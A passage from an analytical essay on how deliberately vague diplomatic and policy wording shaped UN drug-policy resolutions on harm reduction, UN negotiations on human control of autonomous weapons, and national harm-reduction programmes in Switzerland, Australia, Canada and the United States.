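| United States | Opposed the term | Proposed the resolution | Voted against |
| Russia | Rejected Germany's reading | Voted against | Had no vote, but accepted the text |
| China | Made no statement after Germany's | Voted against | Voted in favour |
| Colombia | Opposed any allusion to the term | Voted in favour | Voted in favour |
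| Japan | Objected to separate interpretations | Voted in favour | Voted in favour |
| Argentina | Referred to its own earlier statement | Voted in favour | Voted against |

The US reversals followed changes of president, so new evidence about drugs probably doesn't fully explain them. The reversals also make it misleading to treat a country as a single faction with a fixed view, since the US officials who supported the 2024 resolution may have disagreed with their successors all along.

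### Whether the euphemism helped

A defender of "related support services" could say that the phrase kept governments working together for 15 years. They continued to adopt resolutions by consensus, and some of those resolutions supported measures such as naloxone that might have failed if they had been called harm reduction. The 2019 wording is the best evidence for this view, because governments accepted a description of the idea five years before they voted on the term itself.

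Cooperation did not depend on avoiding the term "harm reduction", though the euphemism may have helped preserve the habit of consensus. Governments had other reasons to cooperate, including trafficking and the control of new drugs, and they continued to do so after 2024. All five resolutions in 2026 passed with at least 43 votes. India called the vote on one because it feared extra costs for medicines, and China called the vote on another because it feared damage to legitimate trade. Consensus had broken down, but mostly for reasons that had little to do with harm reduction.

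Critics think the habit of deciding by consensus allowed opponents to block change. There is strong evidence that this happened with the wording of UN texts. IDPC says sponsors used to remove contentious paragraphs or withdraw proposals when they could not get everyone to agree. Britain complained in 2009 that omitting harm reduction would send "confusing and damaging messages" to governments and agencies dealing with HIV, since other UN bodies recommended it.

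The vote of 38 to 2 shows that a large majority was willing to accept the term by 2024. It doesn't show when that majority formed, because nobody had counted before, or that it would have accepted the original draft with nine references. Governments that supported harm reduction could have called a vote at any earlier session, but they may have feared losing or valued consensus on other subjects more than the term.

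Voting has changed how delegates negotiate. In 2026 the sponsors of a resolution on alternative development stopped negotiating after two days and left the remaining disagreements to a vote, while Finland and Norway kept making concessions. Those concessions may have been sensible, because a phrase that wins by a majority may be less useful in later negotiations than a weaker one that everybody accepts. Delegates used to copy phrases from earlier resolutions because everyone had agreed to them, but IDPC reports that some now resist phrases from resolutions they did not support, including the 2024 wording on harm reduction.

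Germany announced its reading of the 2009 agreement at once and Russia immediately rejected that reading, so both knew they disagreed about what the text meant. Unlike the ambiguous text in the two-faction model, the agreement therefore did not depend on anyone's mistaken forecast. It lasted despite the disagreement, probably because each government applied the words at home and could tolerate what the others did.

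### Money, services and private reasons

The resolutions provided very little money. In 2009 governments promised to invest "increased resources" in drug services but named no sum. The 2024 resolution invited voluntary contributions and made its one new meeting of experts conditional on receiving them. In 2026 the chair said that none of the proposals had implications for the UN's regular budget. *A View from the Community* (2026), published by INPUD, a network of people who use drugs, criticised that year's session for producing no binding commitment to expand harm reduction. Drogriporter, a drug policy site that also supports harm reduction, called the 2026 resolution primarily symbolic, but added that international drug policy often changes first at the symbolic level.

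Symbolic wording could still affect services indirectly. A health ministry might cite a resolution when asking for money, or a donor might treat the term "harm reduction" as permission to fund a clinic. Showing this would require budgets and service figures from before and after each text was adopted, and evidence that officials relied on its wording. Even then, a rise in spending after 2024 might be a response to overdose deaths rather than to the resolution.

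Negotiating records do not contain such figures and are poor evidence of motives. Governments did much of the bargaining in informal meetings, and they seldom publish their instructions to delegates. China did not explain in the plenary why it supported the 2026 resolution. IDPC suggests that a wish to isolate the United States helped bring governments together. That is plausible, but it does not show whether China had changed its mind about harm reduction.

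One exchange in 2026 did concern actual services. Ukraine's delegate said that Russia had stopped harm reduction in Crimea after taking control there in 2014, and that people immediately began to die. Russia's delegate replied that doctors had reduced patients' doses gradually, and that 10 of just over 800 patients had died, though not for lack of methadone. Ukraine put the figures at 805 patients and more than 40 deaths. Neither government disputed that methadone treatment had ended. The 2009 declaration, which refers to "related support services" and mentions opioid maintenance, was in force throughout.

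## The negotiating record on human control of weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone has switched it on, can choose and attack a target without further human action. The most common wording of this definition comes from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, according to the US Air Force's Air University. States that want to ban these weapons therefore describe them in much the same terms as a state that builds them, and both say that people should stay in control.

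Campaigners for a ban and military commanders both say that people should keep control of weapons, but for different reasons. Campaigners object to letting a machine decide who dies. Commanders, whatever they think of a ban, want weapons that attack their intended targets. By 2019, the governments discussing the subject at the UN had agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). But they had not agreed on what the responsible person must do. Human control could mean that a soldier approves every shot or, on a looser reading, that a general approved the weapon's use a month earlier.

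### Control and judgment

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons, began calling for "meaningful human control" in about 2013. The phrase entered diplomacy the following year, when governments started to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Convention has 128 parties and bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. In 2016 its members set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Some governments came to argue that the laws of war already require meaningful human control, and Bruun and colleagues cite as an example a draft protocol that 14 governments submitted in 2023.

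The US directive requires instead that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Control" suggests that a person can still affect what the weapon does, whereas someone can exercise judgment once, before launch, and then do nothing. "Meaningful" implies a minimum without saying what it is, while "appropriate" allows the level to vary with the circumstances and leaves the military to decide what level they require.

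Neither phrase specifies whether a person must decide to buy the weapon, to send it into an area or to fire at a particular target. Neither specifies when the person must decide. A commander may have judged an area free of civilians last week, and civilians may have returned since. It is also unclear how much the person must know. Human Rights Watch warns that operators who do not understand how an AI system reaches its conclusions may be unable to check the targets it recommends or correct its mistakes in time. Even a person who fully understands the system may have no way to stop it.

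### One defensive system, several readings

Suppose a warship carries guns that shoot down incoming missiles. An officer switches them on when the ship enters dangerous waters. From then on, the system detects missiles, ranks them by priority and fires, all within seconds. The officer can switch the system off but has no time to check each target.

| If human control means that a person ... | Is the system under control? |
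|---|---|
| decides to switch it on, knowing what it is likely to do | Yes |
| limits where, for how long and at what kinds of target it fires | Yes, if the officer set those limits |
| can stop it | Yes, but probably too late to prevent a particular shot |
| understands why it chose each target | Perhaps afterwards, but not before it fires |
| approves each target | No |

The American phrase clearly allows this system, because a person can make a useful judgment only before the missiles arrive. "Meaningful human control" is harder to apply. Bruun and colleagues think it implies constant, analytical decision-making by a person, which would rule the system out. Yet some of those who want strict rules would permit it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. The ICRC's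 *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that these are much less likely than other targets to be civilian objects when they are struck. Opposing sides could therefore agree to allow the ship's guns without agreeing on what human control means.

They would find it harder to agree about a similar system that an army sets up beside a road to fire on vehicles carrying troops. The Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily and that returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. Someone switched the system on, limited its area and could turn it off, so on the looser readings it was under human control when it hit the bus.

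### The drafts of 2024 and 2025

The Convention's talks had already failed once, in December 2021. Many countries wanted a ban, but the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel were among those opposed, according to *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021). Two years later the parties gave the expert group until 2026 to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording let the group work on the content without first deciding whether the result would be a treaty.

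The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it. His compromise on the human role was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". Most states endorsed it. India and Israel had reservations and asked whether it would apply to the design of a weapon as well as its use.

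The main dispute was about the phrase's legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross argued that the laws of war already require human judgement and control, if only implicitly. If so, a state that uses a weapon without such control is already breaking the law, even if it refuses to sign a new treaty. The United States considered human judgement and control useful guidance on how to comply with the law, but not existing legal requirements. On that view, they would become binding only through a treaty.

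States also argued over which weapons the text should cover. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", while most others wanted to delete it so that the text would clearly include weapons that injure people or damage property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to apply only to weapons that identify, select and engage targets, since without "identify" it might cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and Britain thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding the word could narrow the scope too much. Bruun and colleagues attribute these disagreements to states' vested interests in which weapons a future agreement would leave out.

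By the end of 2025 the draft answered several questions that the older phrases had left open. Under the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), states would have to limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon could make on its own. A person would have to assess the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics. The weapon could not significantly change the terms of its mission without human intervention, and someone would have to be able to deactivate it in time, unless it could shut down or destroy itself. A navy could probably keep its missile defences under these rules, provided it set the limits beforehand.

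The draft described judgement and control as "needed", but it said only that states "should" take these measures. It was also provisional, because the group had agreed that nothing was settled until everything was.

### September 2026

Under a further draft in July 2026, weapons were to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Mexico's delegate called this crucial to meaningful human control, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The Red Cross was less satisfied, because the draft had dropped an earlier restriction to targets that are military by nature and did not ban weapons designed to attack people. It still urged states to adopt the draft as a basis for negotiating a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 states were ready to negotiate from the draft, up from 42 a year earlier.

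The group held its final session in Geneva in the week ending 4 September. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that a majority supported the draft, but the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat said that the US position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, arguing that the laws of war already govern these weapons. Russia, India and Turkey supported this position.

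The Washington Post later described the last day, drawing on documents and three people familiar with the talks. 谭 (2026) summarised the Post's account for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The cameras were off and civil society observers had left the room. The United States and Russia had each brought around ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. The two countries secured the removal of requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably, that states consider ethics when using them, and that a person review targets chosen by AI before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also highlights the clause on human review.

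A government could reasonably oppose that clause without wanting to give up human control, because applying the clause literally would have made the ship's missile defences useless. This argument does not apply to predictability and reliability, since a navy needs both in a missile defence system.

Delegates argued over where to put the word "human". The draft's "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment", which, read literally, does not specify who or what exercises the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for "human" to apply to both nouns. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the original order but accepted the new one because the text made clear elsewhere that people exercise the control.

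The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts had required the parts to be "functionally integrated". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari reports that the chair explained the new words as meaning the same but avoiding terms that delegations might understand differently. Sari doubts that they mean the same. In a network of sensors, computers and guns, almost any sensor might help to choose a target, and the new wording could make it part of a weapon that states must review. He expects such questions to return in future negotiations.

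The chair did try to settle some questions in advance. According to a United Nations transcript, he told the final session that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its designers intended. A weapon also still meets the definition if a person chooses only a category of targets. On this reading, the ship's guns would seem to count as an autonomous weapon if they could also shoot down a crewed aircraft, even though their purpose is defensive.

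### Different readings on the record

Turkey announced its interpretation before the report was adopted. Its delegate said that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standards and did not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Under this interpretation, a weapon could act on its own, including to protect itself, within limits that a person had authorised earlier. The ship's guns would easily pass this test, and the roadside system might too, unless some other rule of war prohibited it.

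The following week, states discussed the report at a preparatory meeting for the Convention's review conference, where they would decide what to do next. Russia and Austria had both joined the consensus. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate called human control an important element in complying with the law, but said that each state should decide its "specific forms and methods". Austria's delegate said that humans must always remain in control, warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and regretted the last-minute deletions.

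Austria and Russia each knew that the other read the agreed words differently, as Germany and Russia had in 2009 when they disagreed over "related support services" in drug policy. But a government can usually tolerate another country's policy on needle exchanges, while it has more reason to worry about how another country's weapons select targets. An agreement that lets each state interpret human control for itself therefore gives Austria much less of what it wanted.

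### The review conference

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed treaty negotiations, and by the middle of the week 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But decisions required consensus, so any state could block them.

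*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published in the newsletter of an advocacy group that favours a treaty, is the fullest account of the closing days. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening delegates had put its main provisions in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed, and some had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday "protocol" became "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand, and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the draft was still a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and they had been removed by half past three.

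States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028 with no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it optimistically or pessimistically.

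The November dispute was mainly about whether to make law, and much less about what human control means. Løvold does not report any Russian objection to human control. Russia had endorsed the principle in September and could keep doing so because it was not yet binding.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI that month in Shenzhen, China. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released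 after the talks included this agreement.

These two descriptions are even less precise than the text from Geneva. China's applies to AI in general and does not mention weapons. Bessent's mentions military decisions but might require nothing new, since an officer who switches on a ship's guns is involved in a military decision. Without a written text, neither country can easily hold the other to a commitment. In February 2026, both had also declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, where only 35 of 85 countries signed (Pandey, 2026, *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*).

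Bessent's description could still matter as a sign that the US administration accepts the principle, although it has resisted international agreements on the subject. The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but later voted against a similar one, joining Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the US delegation objected to the prospect of global governance.

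### National rules and weapons in use

The US directive requires more than its best-known phrase suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the hardware and software must be tested, and trained operators must be able to readily understand the controls. Operators must also understand what the weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The directive therefore specifies some of what a person must know, but it leaves open which decisions the person must make.

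Several provisions in the directive's 2023 version resemble ones that the United States helped remove in Geneva, according to the Washington Post report. The US government seems to have objected when an international text included measures that its own military was already supposed to follow. It may not have wanted other countries to have a say in them, or it may have been planning to relax them. In June 2026 Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September.

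The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens, and in February 2026 the Pentagon rejected those limits. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats this as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to maintain meaningful safeguards. The dispute shows that the Pentagon did not want a supplier to set the limits, but it is weaker evidence about what limits the Pentagon would set for itself.

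Weapons already in use show that militaries have long accepted some version of the first row in the table. In the late 1950s, the American air defence network SAGE tracked aircraft by radar and showed operators which defences were within range, and the operators ordered the attack. Later US systems carried out every step of an engagement autonomously, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (Al Qubaisi, 2025) describes defensive systems as the most common autonomous weapons. There is less evidence about attack drones. Activists say that drones that can strike targets independently have been used in a few conflicts, but not yet widely.

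### What the open wording achieved

The best argument for the chair's compromise phrase is that it gave the group something to make more precise. After the failure of 2021, states that disagreed about whether to have a treaty spent 30 days in formal meetings discussing what controlling a weapon involves. By the end of 2025, they had a detailed list of measures. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the report a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, even after the deletions. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that much of the value lay in the understanding delegations had built.

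In the final session, the United States and Russia removed some of the clauses that would have made the general commitment to human control more exact, though the commitment itself survived. This weakens the claim that states gradually learn to agree on details. Neither country had to give up much to endorse the commitment, since Russia thought each state should choose its own form of control and the United States did not think the law required human control. The general wording let both support human control in public while opposing a treaty that would have defined it.

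The vague wording probably did not cause the treaty effort to fail, though. Russia and the United States opposed binding rules openly, and a more exact phrase would have given them more to object to. The wording may have done more harm by keeping other governments in the talks. Governments agreed the treaties against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 outside the UN, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could have done the same. In 2025 most of them still preferred to work within the Convention. They had a reason to be patient, because a treaty negotiated elsewhere could define human control exactly but would probably not bind the United States or Russia.

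## Harm reduction in national programmes

UN diplomats could leave their dispute over harm reduction unresolved because none of their resolutions obliged anyone to run a clinic. National governments had to decide which services to allow and who would pay for them. Several had done so long before the UN first voted on the term in 2024.

### A response to HIV

The term "harm reduction" came into use in the mid to late 1980s, although Bewley-Taylor says the principle arguably goes back to Britain in the 1920s. HIV and hepatitis C were spreading among people who injected drugs, and some of those who worked with them in Europe, Oceania and North America set up small local projects to make injecting safer. In 1986 Switzerland reported about 500 HIV cases per million people, the highest rate in Western Europe, and in 1988 and 1989 injecting accounted for about half of its new infections. For *From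 the Mountaintops*, Csete (2010) interviewed 19 people in Switzerland, mostly policymakers and service providers, and all of them named HIV as the main reason the country rethought its drug policy.

*Harm Reduction* (Beirness, Jesseman and colleagues, 2008), a paper for the Canadian Centre on Substance Abuse, describes the main measures. These include needle exchange, supervised injection sites, methadone, the overdose medicine naloxone, prescribed heroin, outreach to people who avoid clinics, and clean pipes for smoking crack cocaine. Each measure works without the others, so a city can run a needle exchange and refuse to open an injection site.

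Taken broadly, "harm reduction" could even cover arresting dealers, but the disputes are about help for people who keep using drugs.

Doctors, police and drug users could each support harm reduction for their own reasons, as the Swiss case shows. In the mid-1980s the medical director of the canton of Zurich threatened to revoke the licence of anyone who distributed syringes. About 300 doctors signed a declaration saying they would do it anyway, and the cantonal legislature then voted to allow it. Annie Mino, who ran Geneva's substance abuse service, later wrote that by insisting on abstinence she and her colleagues had given up on relieving suffering, and that "AIDS opened my eyes". *The Swiss Four Pillars Policy* (Savary, Hallam and Bewley-Taylor, 2009), which quotes her remark, also describes how drug users opened their own centre in 1982, before any official endorsed the idea, with a place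 to inject and a supply of syringes, which were illegal at the time.

Arrests had not solved the drug problem for police. In Zurich, they regularly dispersed crowds of drug users, who gathered again elsewhere. By one estimate, people who needed drug money committed three-quarters of the city's purse-snatchings and a third of its burglaries between 1992 and 1995. An officer who disapproved of heroin could still want addicts in treatment and off the street. Csete could not arrange interviews with police officials, so this account of their motives is second-hand.

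### Whether it condones drug use

Opponents object that a government that hands out needles helps people break its own laws. They fear this makes drug use look acceptable and weakens the pressure to stop. Some also see harm reduction as disguised support for legalising drugs. That suspicion has some basis, since GREA, a Swiss association of addiction specialists that campaigned for the four-pillar policy, also favoured a regulated legal market.

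Beirness and colleagues reply that accepting that someone will use drugs doesn't mean approving of it. Doctors give insulin to people with type 2 diabetes who haven't lost weight, and seat belts protect reckless drivers as well as careful ones. The comparison is imperfect because being overweight is legal and injecting heroin is not. A better reply is that people who break the law still have some claims on the state. The most basic is help staying alive, and people can't recover from addiction unless they survive it.

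The fear that harm reduction encourages drug use is a prediction, so evidence can count against it. In the Swiss trials of prescribed heroin, the number of people starting to use the drug did not rise. In a study that Beirness and colleagues cite, needle exchange was associated with a greater likelihood of entering detoxification. But evidence cannot refute the principle that a state should never assist in wrongdoing, so someone who holds it could accept both findings and still refuse to supply a needle.

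The same person might readily pay for naloxone, because a rescuer uses it after an overdose, whereas a needle makes the next injection possible. Test strips, which detect contaminants such as fentanyl in street drugs, are harder to classify, because a person uses one before taking the drug but the result may be a reason not to take it.

### The Swiss four pillars

Zurich first tried to contain drug use by allowing users to gather, from 1987, in the Platzspitz, a park near the main station, where as many as 1,000 came each day. From 1988 to early 1992 a medical team there gave out about 10 million syringes and responded to 6,700 overdoses. Neighbours and some officials lost patience with the crime and the continuing deaths, and the city closed the park in 1992. The crowd moved to a disused station at Letten, which the city cleared in 1995.

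In 1994 the Swiss federal government endorsed a policy with four "pillars": prevention, treatment, harm reduction and law enforcement. Savary and colleagues regard this as mainly a political invention, since Britain and the Netherlands had already tried similar measures. They argue that the Swiss could agree widely because they rallied around a broad concept that included harm reduction, rather than around that controversial term itself. Everyone could find their own work among the pillars, and the public always saw the least popular measures alongside familiar ones. Drugs also remained illegal, which reassured conservatives.

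The Swiss police retained substantial powers. *Open drug scenes*, a study of five European cities, describes outreach services cooperating with police, who could detain drug users against their will. People who kept causing a public nuisance might end up in "relocation centres", which could lead to something close to compulsory treatment.

The most disputed measure was prescribed heroin, which the government tested on about 1,000 long-term users, most of whom had repeatedly failed in other treatments. Methadone reached far more people. The number of patients receiving it rose from 1,800 in 1987 to 14,000 in 1994.

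Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a new law by collecting 50,000 signatures, or propose a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000. Opponents of the policy from both sides used these powers. The Youth Without Drugs initiative would have ended heroin prescription and made needle programmes and methadone treatment virtually impossible, while a rival initiative proposed to legalise drugs. The results below come from Reuters' *Swiss Vote to Keep Current Drug Policy* (1997), The Examiner's *Swiss Voters Reject Legalisation Of Heroin And Other Narcotics* (1998), JURIST (2008) and Savary and colleagues.

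| Year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Return to a strict abstinence policy | 70.6% against |
| 1998 | Legalise drug use and possession | About 74% against |
| 1999 | Continue heroin prescription | 54.4% in favour |
| 2008 | Write the four pillars into federal law | 68% in favour |
| 2008 | Decriminalise cannabis | 63.2% against |

Voters had not become relaxed about drugs in general, since the same electorate that approved giving heroin to addicts voted to keep punishing people for smoking cannabis.

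Ten of the 26 cantons rejected heroin prescription in 1999, but every canton approved the four pillars in 2008. In Valais, a conservative mountain canton, support rose from 35.4% to 60.6%. Savary and colleagues conclude that people came to support the policy by seeing it work. Their best evidence is that approval was highest in places such as Zurich, Basel and Geneva, which had the most services. But those cantons had also been among the most favourable in 1999, when the vote was about heroin prescription alone. The 2008 vote was about a package that also included policing and prevention, so some of the increase may come from voters who liked the package more than its most controversial part.

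### Shares, votes, budgets and results

The policy gave each profession a recognised role. According to Ruth Dreifuss, the minister responsible at the time, police and judicial officials took part in the federal discussions on equal terms with doctors. The federal offices for health, justice and police later issued the drug policy jointly. Cantons decided how to police drugs day to day and could decline to offer harm reduction services. This made the settlement easier to accept, because a rural canton could vote for the law without having to open an injection room. Opponents campaigned in 2008 on the claim that the law would force cantons to open such rooms.

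Budgets probably helped too, mainly because the police kept theirs. Law enforcement remained the most expensive pillar, and arrests stayed high long after the policy changed. Between 1991 and 1999, the federal government also supported more than 300 drug programmes with over 15 million Swiss francs a year. After the 1999 vote, the government required health insurers to cover heroin treatment, so it no longer depended on trial funding.

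The Swiss People's Party, which opposed the four-pillar policy, became the country's largest party in the 2000s. Parliament failed to pass a new drug law in 2003 and 2004 but passed one in March 2008. Opponents then forced a referendum, which gave the law a majority they could not easily dismiss. The coalition behind the policy was broad enough to survive the growth of its main opponent, but it was not a consensus among all factions in Rawls's sense, because the party never accepted the four pillars.

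That coalition's 2008 posters appealed to what its voters wanted. One showed an older couple grateful that treatment had helped their son quit drugs, and another showed a mother who wanted parks free of syringes. Voters could agree with either poster without approving of drug use. GREA wanted a legal market but campaigned for the law because it feared a return to pure prohibition.

Evaluations of the first projects showed good results and, Savary and colleagues report, helped to reconcile conservatives who wanted public order with progressives who wanted social inclusion. *Heroin-assisted treatment in Switzerland* also credits careful evaluation, adjustments based on the findings and extensive public debate. The share of Swiss people who considered drugs one of the country's five most serious problems fell from 64% in 1988 to 12% in 2002.

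The figures for health and crime are impressive:

- Drug-related deaths fell from 350–400 a year in the early 1990s to 150–200 in the following decade, according to an evaluation by Peter Reuter and Domenic Schnoz that Drug Policy Facts quotes.
- The estimated number of new heroin users in Zurich fell from 850 in 1990 to 150 in 2002.
- HIV infections linked to drug use fell to an eighth of their earlier level within ten years.
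- Among patients prescribed heroin, the share with permanent jobs rose from 14% to 32%, as *Policy makers ignoring science and scientists ignoring policy* reports.

It is less clear how much of this the policy caused. Reuter and Schnoz, whom the Swiss government had invited to assess the policy, considered its direct impact negligible. They thought heroin use might have declined because the generation that took it up in the peak years was ageing and younger people preferred other drugs. They did not deny that patients benefited, or that clean needles had probably reduced infections. An expert review for the World Health Organization found that heroin prescription was feasible and that patients reported better health and less crime. But the trials had no suitable comparison group, so the reviewers could not tell whether the improvements came from the heroin or from the counselling and other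 support provided with it.

This uncertainty may not have mattered much to the coalition, because voters could see that the crowds had gone from the parks, whatever had caused the decline in heroin use. A settlement can therefore gain support from results that its measures only partly produced, and could presumably lose support if conditions worsened for other reasons.

It also had a drawback for some of its supporters. Critics told Csete that harm reduction in Switzerland had narrowed to medical care, while housing, work and the wider rights of drug users received too little attention. She wonders whether a more organised voice for drug users would have changed this. Drug users seem to have had less say in the policy than the other groups that wanted it.

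The policy has nevertheless lasted. The Federal Office of Public Health's *The four-pillar policy* presents the Swiss government's addiction strategy for 2017 to 2024 as building on the four pillars, which an official commission had proposed extending to all forms of addiction.

### Harm minimisation in Australia

Australia has called its national drug policy "harm minimisation" since 1985. The term covers reducing supply, demand and harm, so police and health services both have a role, much as they do in Switzerland. Unlike the Swiss, Australians never voted on their policy in a national referendum. The policy's longevity suggests that such a settlement can last without one, provided that each profession can regard the policy as its own.

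But a term that includes policing can stay in use while people still disagree about which health measures a government should allow, as they do over pill testing in Australia. Chemists at a festival, for instance, might analyse a drug and tell its owner what it contains. *'Worth the test?'* argues that such services can also put users in touch with support and help officials monitor the drug market. It adds that Australian policymakers seemed to take limited account of European evidence for this, and traces part of the problem to a habit of judging drug policy by whether people abstain, even though Australia is committed to minimising harm.

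The policymakers' caution had some justification, since no study had fully tested under controlled conditions whether pill testing reduces harm. Both sides could appeal to harm minimisation, supporters of pill testing by offering to test the pills and opponents by trying to keep people from taking them. Australia's experience is therefore better evidence that the term "harm minimisation" can last than that the people who use it agree on measures.

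### Canada's argument over the name

Canada also adopted the term early. *Defining harm reduction* (1995) reports that harm reduction had become the basis of the country's drug strategy, but calls the concept poorly defined because virtually any drug policy tries to reduce harm. *Fighting addiction's death row* reports that Vancouver's city council also adopted the Swiss four-pillar framework in 2001, and describes a rule that lets police stay away from overdoses so that fear of prosecution doesn't deter people from calling for help.

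By 2008 Beirness and colleagues thought the term "harm reduction", once clear and simple, had "polarized groups with a common goal" and was obstructing useful services. Supporters and opponents accepted or rejected a long list of separate measures as a package, even though few people object to nicotine patches and many object to supervised injection sites. The paper recommended dropping the term and judging each measure by its own evidence.

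The 1995 paper casts doubt on part of this diagnosis because it suggests that the term was never very clear. Instead, the goodwill of the people interpreting it may have changed. Beirness and colleagues also present no survey or funding data showing that the name itself did the damage, although the experiments on "overdose prevention sites" suggest that names do affect public support. Opponents would probably have campaigned against injection sites under any name.

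Some supporters had a principled reason to keep the term "harm reduction", which they regarded as a philosophy and not just a list of services. Beirness and colleagues feared that insisting on the whole philosophy would confirm opponents' suspicions. But a list of services contains no principle for keeping the least popular one, or for restoring it if an official removes it.

### American money without the label

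In July 2025 the US government did something close to what the Canadian paper had proposed, but with much less sympathy for the idea behind the label. In an executive order, Donald Trump had told the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), which funds addiction services, not to pay for "harm reduction" efforts that "only facilitate illegal drug use". In a letter to grant recipients on 29 July, SAMHSA (2025) rejected harm reduction as an ideological and poorly defined concept and listed the supplies it would still fund.

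The letter's argument about naloxone, similar to the Canadian one, was that associating the medicine with harm reduction had kept it out of some communities. This is plausible, since a sheriff who distrusts harm reduction may still want his deputies to be able to revive someone. The list also included fentanyl test strips, which SAMHSA had promoted since 2021, according to *SAMHSA Reverses Administration's Policy On Paying For Fentanyl Detection Strips*.

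Nine months later, on 24 April 2026, SAMHSA (2026) issued a new list.

| Measure | 29 July 2025 | 24 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Naloxone and similar medicines | Funded | Funded |
| Wound care, and home tests for HIV and hepatitis | Funded | Funded |
| Test strips for people who use drugs | Funded | Not funded |
| Test strips that police and health workers use in their jobs | Funded | Funded |
| Buying syringes for illegal drugs | Not funded | Not funded |
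| Distributing such syringes | Not mentioned | Not funded |
| Pipes for safer smoking | Not funded | Not funded |
| Sterile water for drug use | Not funded | Not funded |
| Hotlines that keep people company while they use drugs | Not mentioned | Not funded |

Some accounts make the second letter look more sweeping than it was. NACo's *SAMHSA implements new harm reduction restrictions in updated guidance* (2026), a summary for county governments, lists sterile water among the new exclusions, though the 2025 letter had already excluded it. The word "distribute" was new, however, and could matter. Congress has long refused to pay for needles, but since 2016 it has allowed federal money to cover staff and other costs of needle programmes in places at risk of an HIV or hepatitis outbreak, as a protest letter from Democratic lawmakers explains (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). A grant recipient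 might now wonder whether a nurse on a federal salary may hand out needles that a charity bought.

The compromise on needles is a good example of a precise settlement, because it lets supporters run exchanges while opponents can still say that no federal money buys needles. Faces and Voices of Recovery's *May 2026 Monthly Policy Update* (2026) quotes the relevant clause from the 2026 spending law, so the compromise was still in force when SAMHSA wrote its second letter.

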